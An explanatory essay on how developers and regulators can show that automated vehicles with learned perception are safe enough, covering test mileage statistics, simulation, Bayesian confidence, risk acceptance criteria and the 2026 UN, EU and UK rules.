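Developers change the detector too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only for the same version of the software. The reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Retraining carries the same risk. If the owner of the 100 test cars retrains the detector every month, each version is driven about 1.8 million miles. If no deaths occurred, those miles would support a limit of about 164 deaths per 100 million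 miles, or 150 times the rate for human drivers.

### Surprises that never repeat

Even a very long test may do little to improve a car. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, shows this with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

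In one scenario there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. During the test the developers see each kind about ten times. With luck they fix them all, and the car becomes very safe.

In the other world there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The developers see about as many surprises as in the first world, roughly 1,000, but nearly all are of different kinds. If they fix every kind they see, 99% of the kinds remain. The car then meets a surprise once in 1.01 million miles instead of once in a million, so the billion miles of testing have made it only 1% safer.

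The second world has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many rare events together account for much of the risk. The 3/n bound would still be valid if a car drove a billion miles without failing, however many kinds of surprise there were. But the heavy tail prevents developers from reaching that record by driving until the car fails, fixing the cause and driving again.

The two worlds are illustrative, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides. But a developer can find out which world a car is in by checking whether the surprises repeat. Some conventional software has also had many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

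By 2026 Koopman had become more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many rare cases to catch them all, and that retraining may not even fix a known case. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that models trained to drive directly from sensor data are harder to correct, but calls this speculation. One failed attempt doesn't show how often retraining fails, but it is a reason to test repairs instead of assuming they worked.

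### Counting near misses

Crashes and near misses are more common than deaths, so a developer can learn about them sooner. Using the American figures, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show that a self-driving car crashes no more often than human drivers do. About one reported crash in 174 is fatal. If the same proportion held for self-driving cars, those 1.6 million miles would also show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do, which would otherwise take 275 million miles.

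A developer who uses crash rates to judge the risk of death has to assume that self-driving cars' crashes are about as severe as those of human drivers. A car that avoids minor collisions but fails to detect pedestrians at night could crash less often than human drivers and still cause more deaths. The ratio of deaths to crashes is uncertain even for human drivers, since one estimate cited by Kalra and Paddock doubles the number of crashes to account for unreported ones.

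Takeovers by a safety driver are even more common, but Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that extrapolate from the trend in takeovers. The number of takeovers can fall because the software has improved, but also because the company chose easier routes or the safety drivers became less cautious.

Near misses are more useful as warnings. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe an argument in which the developer monitors unusual situations closely and responds to each near miss before a similar situation causes an accident. The argument depends on getting the warning first, so it fails if one event, such as a power cut that switches off the traffic lights across a city, triggers the same weakness in many cars at once. It is also weak in Koopman's second world, because the next surprise will probably differ in kind from the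 last near miss.

### Simulating the rare events

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Mcity (2019), a research centre at the University of Michigan, proposed a test in three parts: accelerated testing of the scenarios behind the most common crashes, a check that the car can handle most ordinary driving, and a set of extreme cases. Such a test can show what a car is able to do, but the developer also has to know how often each scenario occurs to calculate a failure rate from it.

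Importance sampling is one way to put the frequencies back in. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one real drive in 10,000, and the car hits 1% of these pedestrians. This causes one crash in a million drives, so a simulator that copied real traffic would need about a million drives to show one. The developer instead makes a pedestrian step out on every second simulated drive. In 10,000 drives this happens 5,000 times, and the car crashes about 50 times. Each crash then gets a weight of 1/5,000, because pedestrians step out 5,000 times as often in the simulator as on the road. The estimate is

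50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000 = one crash in a million drives

which is correct, with a hundredth of the effort. But if pedestrians really step out on one drive in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and further simulated drives would never reveal it.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to a complete driving system, including its learned parts. In a highway scenario, it was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random simulation. As in the example with the van, the estimates depend on an assumed distribution of normal traffic.

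According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020 and more than 10 billion in simulation, so the number of simulated miles is no longer the main obstacle. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, still considers the number of tests that a brute-force approach would need infeasible, even in simulation. The harder question is whether simulated miles are as good evidence of safety as real ones.

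Suppose a carmaker simulates three million approaches to a pedestrian without a failure, which gives an upper bound of one failure per million approaches. Suppose also that one real pedestrian in 1,000 wears reflective clothing, which the simulator renders like ordinary cloth, and that the car fails to detect half of the people wearing it. The real failure rate is then at least one in 2,000, or 500 times the bound. Simulating another three million approaches without a failure would halve the bound but leave the real rate unchanged. The IIHS track tests give carmakers reason to take this possibility seriously.

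The carmaker can compare the simulator with real drives, which works well for common situations. Rare situations provide few real events for comparison, which is why the carmaker wanted a simulator. Staged tests on a track help, but Koopman objects that track tests and simulation each "only tests things you have thought of".

Developers can also weaken the evidence by rerunning a fixed set of simulations and correcting the car until it passes. The car is then free only of the bugs that this set can find, a problem that Koopman and colleagues call the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. The final pass may reflect the repeated corrections more than the car's safety in other scenarios. Passing scenarios that the developers have never seen would be better evidence.

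### Dividing up the possible inputs

For a learned classifier, the developer can also use the fact that similar inputs usually have the same correct answer. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating the probability that a model misclassifies a randomly chosen input. The method combines an operational profile, which states how often each kind of input occurs in use, with robustness evidence from tests of how the model's answer changes when an input changes slightly.

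In simplified form, the developer divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates the error rate in each, and weights it by how often inputs from that region occur. In an invented example, 90% of pedestrians are walking upright and the detector gets 0.1% of them wrong. Another 9% are in wheelchairs, with 1% wrong, and the last 1% are hidden behind umbrellas, with 20% wrong. The total is

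0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.38%

More than half of the errors come from the umbrellas, so the developer knows where to look first.

The robustness tests let each labelled image stand for a small region around it instead of a single point. The developer has to assume that the right answer is the same throughout that region, which is reasonable for a little sensor noise because it doesn't change whether the image shows a person. The operational profile is much harder to justify. If the developer believes that umbrellas hide 1% of pedestrians and the real figure on a rainy day is 10%, the calculation will be badly wrong, and a region that nobody has thought of gets no weight.

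Real images also need far more than three regions. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, and even halving each number's range would give 2³⁰⁷² regions. Dong and colleagues revised an earlier version of their method to make it more practical at scale, and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Their method gives an error rate per input, so a developer still has to account for runs of errors on successive images before claiming anything about accidents.

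### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants very high assurance from a feasible test must start with very strong beliefs about the system. Conservative Bayesian inference lets a developer use such a belief without claiming more than it supports. Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, ask the developer for a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the rate p that the developer wants to claim. Since this leaves many possibilities open, the method calculates with the least favourable one. If there are no failures in n trials, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

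θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a carmaker wants to claim that its brake fails in at most one approach in 1,000. Before testing, it is 90% confident that it met its engineering goal of one in 100,000. After 760 failure-free approaches, the first term is 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893, and the second is 0.1 × 0.467 = 0.047. Dividing the first term by the sum of the two gives 0.893 ÷ 0.940, or 95% confidence in the claim. The 3/n bound would have required about 3,000 failure-free approaches. If the carmaker had been only 10% confident before testing, it would have needed about 5,200.

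Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison for road deaths. They assume that a company set out to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and now wants to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the company was 90% confident before testing that it had met its original goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If it was 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

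The saving is real, but confidence was already 90% before the first mile, and the test only raises it to 95%. No amount of failure-free driving could support a claim stricter than the original goal. A single death would also raise the mileage needed to claim at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles from about 190 million, by the formula above, to 3.9 billion. This is because the least favourable possibility is then that a car which met the goal would be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that this car didn't meet it.

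One possible source of the 90% confidence is a good record with earlier products. If an observer starts with no opinion and the last n projects all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90%. But to show by testing alone that one of those earlier cars met the goal, the company would have needed about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

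Zhao and colleagues prefer to base prior confidence on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same kind of protection for much the same reason. They consider testing alone insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks". Dong and colleagues suggest that their estimates for learned components could also supply prior confidence, but any mistake in the operational profile would then carry over into the result.

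The method can also count evidence from an old version of the software towards a new one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. After retraining its pedestrian detector, a company would need good grounds to claim even 80% confidence.

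## How much remaining risk do standards and laws accept?

A test can show that a failure rate is below a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit first. Kalra and Paddock used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles because that was the rate for American drivers. Other acceptance criteria come from mining, the railways and medicine, and developers of learned functions now borrow from all of them.

### Weighing risk against cost

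The British criterion comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a coal miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The law required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

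Engineers call the resulting rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE, the workplace safety regulator, added numbers to it after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and in 2001 it set out the limits for industry in general:

- A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions.
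- Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

Suppose that, for a risk in the middle range, an extra sensor would cost £50,000 a year and prevent 0.01 deaths a year. If the analyst values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000 a year, and the sensor costs 2.5 times that. The developer can leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has never fixed a ratio for gross disproportion, but at the Sizewell B inquiry it suggested a factor of 2 where the risk to the public is low and 10 where it is high. By those factors, the developer could leave out this sensor if the risk were low but not if it were high.

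### Comparing the new system with the old one

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be no riskier than a comparable existing one. The limit comes from the existing system's record rather than from a number fixed in the rule. "Overall" means that one kind of accident may become more common if others become rarer by at least as much.

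A positive risk balance is slightly stricter. A German government ethics commission proposed it for automated driving in 2017, saying that authorities should license such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission added that technically unavoidable residual risks need not prevent their introduction if the balance is positive.

A third railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), bases its limit on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, rather than on the risk of the old system. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that to any individual's risk of death, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The usual explanation is that people live with about 20 technical systems at once. Children's death rates have fallen since engineers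 chose these figures, to nearer 1 in 10,000 in much of western Europe, so repeating the calculation today would roughly halve the limit.

### Weighing risk against benefit

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's top management has to write a policy for choosing one, considering the law, relevant standards and the state of the art. The manufacturer then reduces each risk, first through the design, then protective measures, and finally warnings and training. If a risk is still above the acceptable level and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may compare it with the medical benefit. The manufacturer also has to judge the overall residual risk, since several small risks can add up to a large one.

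A device that kills 1 patient in 1,000 would fail every railway criterion, but it may still be acceptable under ISO 14971 if it treats a disease that would otherwise kill 1 patient in 10. Comparing risk with benefit is fairly simple when the same patient receives both, but much harder for an automated vehicle, whose passengers benefit while pedestrians share the risk.

### One shuttle, two answers

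Suppose a local authority wants to replace ten human-driven minibuses with automated shuttles. The ten vehicles run for 50,000 hours a year in total. About 2,000 people ride in them or walk along the route, and the most exposed of these people bear three times the average risk. The authority considers the same shuttle for two routes, and all the figures are invented:

| | Quiet town streets | Fast rural road |
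|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected with minibuses | 1 in 400 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Deaths expected with shuttles | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Yearly risk to the most exposed person, with shuttles | About 1 in 133,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| GAMAB | Reject | Accept |
| MEM (limit 1 in 100,000) | Accept | Reject |

In town, the shuttles are twice as dangerous as the minibuses, so GAMAB rules them out, although no individual's risk exceeds the MEM limit. On the rural road, the shuttles halve deaths, which satisfies GAMAB, but the most exposed person still faces three times the risk that MEM permits. If the authority follows MEM there and keeps the minibuses, that person faces six times the permitted risk.

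The result of a GAMAB assessment also depends on what counts as the existing system. If most of the shuttle's passengers in town would otherwise have driven, and their cars would have caused a death every 100 years, the shuttle would halve the risk and pass. A developer who can choose the comparison can therefore influence the result, so an assessor should check that choice before the calculations.

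Neither criterion solves the measurement problem. The town shuttles' expected death rate is one per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, they would have to run for 600 years without a death to demonstrate that rate, so the developer needs a target that testing can verify.

### From a death rate to a braking rate

A validation target is a measurable value that the developer uses to argue that the acceptance criterion is met. An annex to the 2019 version of ISO 21448 uses unwanted emergency braking as an example, and the 2022 edition gives a general formula:

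A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

- A is the acceptance criterion, expressed as a rate of harm.
- R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, here ghost braking.
- P(E) is the probability that ghost braking happens in a situation where it can cause harm, such as when another car is close behind.
- P(C) is the probability that the people involved then fail to prevent the accident.
- P(S) is the probability that the accident is as severe as the criterion assumes.

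For the town shuttle, suppose the developer adopts the minibuses' record as its limit, which is 5 deaths in 100 million hours. Ghost braking is only one of the ways in which the shuttle could kill someone, so the developer allots it a tenth of the total, or 5 deaths in a billion hours. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, that its driver fails to stop in 5% of those, and that 1 in 1,000 of the resulting low-speed collisions kills someone. The developer can then solve for R:

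R = 0.000000005 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001) = 0.001 per hour

The target is at most one ghost braking per 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without one would support that target with 95% confidence, and ten shuttles could drive those hours in about three weeks. The same fleet would have to run for 12,000 years without such a death to demonstrate the original limit directly.

The shorter test is justified entirely by the three probabilities, so the developer needs evidence for each of them. They must describe the situations in which ghost braking happens, so it is a mistake to use averages for all traffic. If a learned detector mostly brakes for the shadow of one bridge, and traffic there is dense enough that a car is close behind half the time, the risk from each ghost braking is five times as high. The target rate then has to fall to one ghost braking in 5,000 hours, and the test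 grows to 15,000 hours.

The formula can also leave out a way people get hurt. The calculation above, for example, does not count standing passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes hard, which can happen with no other vehicle nearby. A limit on deaths also does not guarantee an acceptable number of injuries. Ghost braking once every 1,000 hours would still cause a rear-end collision in this fleet about every four years. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation with a criterion for injuries and use the stricter of the two targets.

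The share of the accepted risk allotted to ghost braking, one tenth, is also a choice. A developer who increases it has to make the shuttle better at something else, such as detecting pedestrians, to stay within the total.

### The UN driving rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted a set of rules for automated driving, as UN Regulation 185 under a 1958 agreement and as UN Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement and voted under the 1998 one, which has no mutual recognition.

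Both require the manufacturer to submit a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and both compare the system with human drivers. The proposed text of Regulation 185, quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), requires "as a general concept" that the system's level of safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Neither the risk requirement nor the comparison includes a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also finds no single "bright-line performance metric".

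The manufacturer therefore has to decide what a competent and careful driver would achieve. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a regulation tracker's summary of proposed guidance, describes approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour. Under the proposal, manufacturers may combine them, and no approach is presumed to be better.

This choice can change whether a vehicle passes. UN Regulation 157, an older set of rules for automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that a car is cutting in, takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. With the same response, that driver would need about 14 metres to stop for a pedestrian at 30 km/h. A shuttle travelling at that speed that hits someone who steps out 10 metres ahead would therefore do no worse than the reference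 driver. But a careful driver passing parked vans outside a school might have slowed to 20 km/h, and could then stop in about 8 metres with the same response. An examiner who judged behaviour could fail the shuttle for not slowing down.

"Unreasonable risk" is no more precise. Under guidance proposed by the engineering body SAE and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), performance problems found after release would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of their frequency and severity showed an unreasonable risk within the operating domain. This is sensible but circular, since it leaves open how frequent or severe the problems have to be. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* is more specific, listing 12 criteria for deciding whether a driverless system is ready, including predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and interactions with vulnerable road users. Separate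 criteria prevent a good average from hiding a poor result for cyclists, but somebody still has to set the threshold for each one.

The rules also assume that the software doesn't learn in the vehicle in ways that change how it drives, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. This at least gives the assessor a fixed model to judge. A manufacturer can still retrain a detector and install it as an update, but the rules require controlled processes for doing so.

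### When the UN rules take effect

Press reports gave different expected dates for the rules to enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "in roughly one month", while the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that it would be January 2027. The two instruments follow different procedures.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force as of October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027.

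The committee for the 1998 agreement voted to establish Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Bennett Jones expected it to enter into force about a month after formal notification. Either date makes little difference to a manufacturer, because the regulation binds nobody until a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each member is expected to start that process after the vote, and a member that can't adopt the text must tell the forum why.

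### The European Union: a number in a footnote

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already covered the approval of fully automated vehicles like the shuttle. It requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to passengers and other road users.

The annexes, as published in 2022, require the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 1 death in 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. Such a number is rare in this field, but a single figure for a whole continent can be too lenient for a particular service. For example, the town shuttle meets the criterion exactly but is twice as dangerous as the minibuses it would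 replace.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected to criteria of this kind while the rules were in draft. It wanted manufacturers to use recent accident data for the particular area and service, and to improve on the accident rate in those data instead of matching it. The town shuttle would fail under this proposal. But local data are sparse. Ten minibuses that cause one death in 400 years leave almost no record of deaths, so the manufacturer would have to estimate their death rate from less serious accidents.

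The EU's AI Act has a more general rule. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard of a high-risk AI system, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set an acceptable level or specify who decides. The provider, usually the developer, has to run the risk management process, so it makes the judgement first. It must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", a phrase that, unlike ALARP, doesn't mention cost.

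An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Even then, Article 9(5) will not apply directly to the shuttle, because the Act leaves cars and buses to vehicle law. The Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles.

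### Great Britain: a standard without a target

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim resembles GAMAB with a better-than-average driver as the existing system, and the second is a positive risk balance.

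Careful and competent drivers are a stricter standard than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose drivers cause 100 deaths in 10 billion miles, and impaired drivers account for 5% of the miles but 30% of the deaths. The others cause 70 deaths in 9.5 billion miles, a rate about a quarter below the average. The difference depends on who counts as impaired, which the Act doesn't define.

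The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

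The Department for Transport published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026. It sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, which is equivalence with careful and competent drivers. The department argues that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay vehicles that are expected to save lives. The draft contains ten principles, including that vehicles should respond to hazards proactively and stay within the limits of their design.

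The department considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Its strongest reason was that trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results soon. There are about 5 deaths per billion vehicle miles on British roads, so a developer would need some 600 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles are even as safe as the average driver. The department's other reasons were that accident rates differ between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and the number of casualties becomes known only after the vehicles are in use.

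The draft relies on behaviour instead. The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers. British driving examiners have helped adapt the framework of the ordinary driving test for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would compare the vehicle with someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

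Passing a short driving test is weaker evidence of general competence for a learned function than for a person. An examiner can pass a learner driver after a short drive because someone who copes with that much traffic can almost certainly recognise a road worker too. SMIRK's final driving scenarios did not reveal its trouble with the road worker, and a driving test could easily miss a similar problem.

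Two of the principles would help if assessors used data to enforce them. Principle 6 includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, so assessors would need separate results for groups such as road workers. Under principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company could not rely on a comparison with average drivers in an American city.

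### Who accepts the risk?

The same safety case can end up in front of quite different people:

| Regime | Who sets the criterion | Who decides whether the system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP in British workplaces | Parliament and the courts, with guideline limits from HSE | The employer or operator; HSE or a court may later disagree |
| ISO 21448 | The developer | The developer |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer's top management | The manufacturer; an outside body reviews many devices before sale |
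| UN Regulation 185 | The member countries, in general terms | The approval authority of one member country |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Each country, when it adopts the text | In Canada and the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own compliance; elsewhere it depends on national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | The EU legislature requires "acceptable" risk without setting a level | The provider; an outside body checks some products |
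| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Parliament sets the minimum; the Secretary of State for Transport adds the principles | The Secretary of State |

*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, describes how an approval authority reviews safety cases under one of the two UN instruments and a designated assessor reviews them under the other. Under both, the manufacturer has already chosen the reference driver, the comparison data and the validation targets. The reviewer can reject these choices but has no official number to compare them with.

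Mutual recognition makes the first reviewer's judgement more important. If a manufacturer can apply to any of several authorities under Regulation 185, it could choose the one most likely to accept its argument, and the other members would have to recognise the result. In Britain, a vehicle with UN approval also needs the Secretary of State's authorisation before it may drive itself. The Secretary of State must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, which will provide evidence on whether accepting the risk was right.

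## Why is the remaining risk of a learned function harder to accept?

An approval authority could hesitate to approve the automated shuttle even if the developer's estimated death rate is below the limit. It may doubt the estimate, or see that most of the remaining deaths would be in one group of people. It may object that the developer already knows the shuttle will miss some pedestrians, or it may be unable to say who would be responsible for a death. These objections can also apply to functions that aren't learned, but learning makes each of them harder to answer. Delaying approval also has a downside, because people die on the roads in the meantime.

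### How uncertain is the estimate?

After 3,000 failure-free approaches, a carmaker can claim that its brake fails at most once in 1,000 approaches, but only if those were the right approaches to test. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, sort such doubts into four levels, using a scale by Dow. For a pedestrian brake, the levels might look like this:

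1. Chance: if the brake failed in exactly one approach in 1,000, it would fail about ten times in 10,000 approaches, but sometimes six times and sometimes fourteen.
2. Degree of belief: the carmaker doesn't know the failure rate and has to estimate it. The confidence interval is wide after 300 approaches and narrower after 3,000.
3. Completeness of the evidence: the carmaker may have driven all 3,000 approaches in summer, when nobody wears a winter coat.
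4. Knowledge of the structure: the carmaker may not know what makes the detector miss people. If nobody suspects that reflective material matters, nobody will ask whether the tests included enough of it.

People can describe levels 1 and 2 with statistics. At level 3 they can still give subjective probabilities, and at level 4 they can at best rank what they think they know. Another 3,000 summer approaches would narrow the interval at level 2 but change nothing at levels 3 and 4.

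Burton and Herd also grade how severe the uncertainty is at each level, from certainty through "mild" and "severe" to ignorance. Mild uncertainty leaves enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability, while severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one. They have high confidence in a safety argument only if its claims involve no more than mild uncertainty at any of the four levels. For a pedestrian detector, they find that an incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is could leave severe uncertainty, or even ignorance, at level 4.

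Can an estimate like this meet an acceptance criterion at all? Suppose the criterion is one failure in 1,000 approaches, and the tests support one in 3,000 if their assumptions are right. The carmaker is 95% confident in those assumptions. If they are wrong, the brake might fail every time, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.95 × 1/3,000 + 0.05 × 1 = about 5%

which is 50 times the limit. But suppose a simple backup keeps the failure rate below one in 100 even when the assumptions are wrong. The second term then shrinks to 0.05 × 1/100, the total is about one in 1,200, and the brake passes. The carmaker doesn't have to know how the detector will fail in unforeseen conditions, as long as something else limits the consequences.

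The 95% is itself a judgement, and an assessor can ask how confident the carmaker is in it. Burton and Herd cite the term "uncertainty escalator" for this regress.

Defenders of learned functions can correctly point out that conventional software never had a measured failure rate either. But a reviewer can read conventional code to find out which inputs affect the result. Learned functions therefore introduce much of the uncertainty at level 4.

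Burton and Herd suggest restricting the conditions of use, collecting evidence during operation, and loosening the restrictions as the evidence accumulates, or tightening them if it contradicts the assumptions. They also suggest simplifying the requirement so that the system has to detect every obstacle, human or not. Developers would then not have to define a pedestrian, but the car would again brake for cardboard boxes.

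### The same mistake in every car

A human driver who misjudges a situation is one among millions, but 10,000 cars with the same detector will all tend to miss the same kinds of people. Cummings, a speaker at a National Academies panel, gave the example of Cruise, which expanded its self-driving service to San Francisco without training the cars enough on articulated buses. She argued that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another. A fleet's risk can also jump without any change to the cars, for instance if a city's road crews all get new jackets that the detector recognizes less reliably.

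The best counterargument is that a manufacturer can also repair all the cars at once, whereas other drivers learn almost nothing from one driver's crash. This is an advantage when a crash or near miss reveals the problem early. The advantage is smaller if retraining makes the detector miss other people, so Burton and Herd want developers to show that an update that improves one property doesn't unacceptably degrade another.

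Patterned errors can also concentrate the risk on particular groups, and it is hard to guess which ones. SMIRK's developers named children as the most troublesome group, but the road worker accounted for most of the rejections by its out-of-distribution check. A carmaker therefore has to count misses separately by age, skin tone, clothing, mobility aids and anything else that might matter.

Testing gives weaker assurance for small groups, even if the detector works equally well for everyone. If wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, about 30 of 3,000 failure-free approaches will involve them. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 for pedestrians in general but one in ten for wheelchair users. To give wheelchair users the same assurance, the carmaker would need 3,000 approaches to them, or 300,000 approaches in total if it kept the same mix of pedestrians.

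A car can shift risk between people even when it detects everyone. It might drive closer to a small car than to a truck in the next lane, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Human drivers do this too, but *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that it transfers risk without anyone's consent. Smaller and cheaper cars could eventually be in a disproportionate number of crashes. According to *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems*, the developer would have to justify such a choice in the safety case.

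### Thirty fewer deaths, ten more pedestrians

Suppose that automated cars replace human drivers in a region, with this result:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Total deaths fall by 30%, so the cars pass any criterion based on that total, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. A regulator could try to allow for this by giving pedestrian deaths more weight. If each counted as three deaths, the weighted total would still fall, from 140 to 130. The cars would fail only if a pedestrian's death counted more than four times as much as anyone else's, and no obvious principle supports a particular weight.

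Philip Koopman rejects such weighting altogether. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that American road deaths drop from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. He expects the public to react to the 10,000 children, not to the 30,000 lives saved. He proposes several thresholds that a car has to meet separately, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. The car should be no worse than comparable human-driven vehicles overall, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, follow the rules of the road, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise lists risk transfer, negligence and equity among the reasons why being "better than a human driver" isn't enough.

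The strongest case for accepting the 70 deaths is that someone who didn't know whether they would be walking or riding would choose the automated cars. This argument is persuasive if most people walk and ride in similar proportions, but much less so for someone who can't afford the cars and only gets the higher risk, as in another of Koopman's hypothetical cases.

The regulator's decision should also depend on the alternatives. If the cars could drive more slowly near crossings, pedestrian deaths might stay at 20 while other deaths fell to 55, for a total of 75. Under Koopman's threshold, five more people would then die each year than with the faster cars, but 25 fewer than with human drivers. He accepts this kind of trade-off, writing that society may at first have to settle for saving somewhat fewer lives. If no such design exists, his threshold keeps the human drivers, which is hard to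 defend because ten fewer pedestrians but forty more other people would die. His thresholds are most convincing as a way to make developers look for the slower car before they ask for approval of the faster one.

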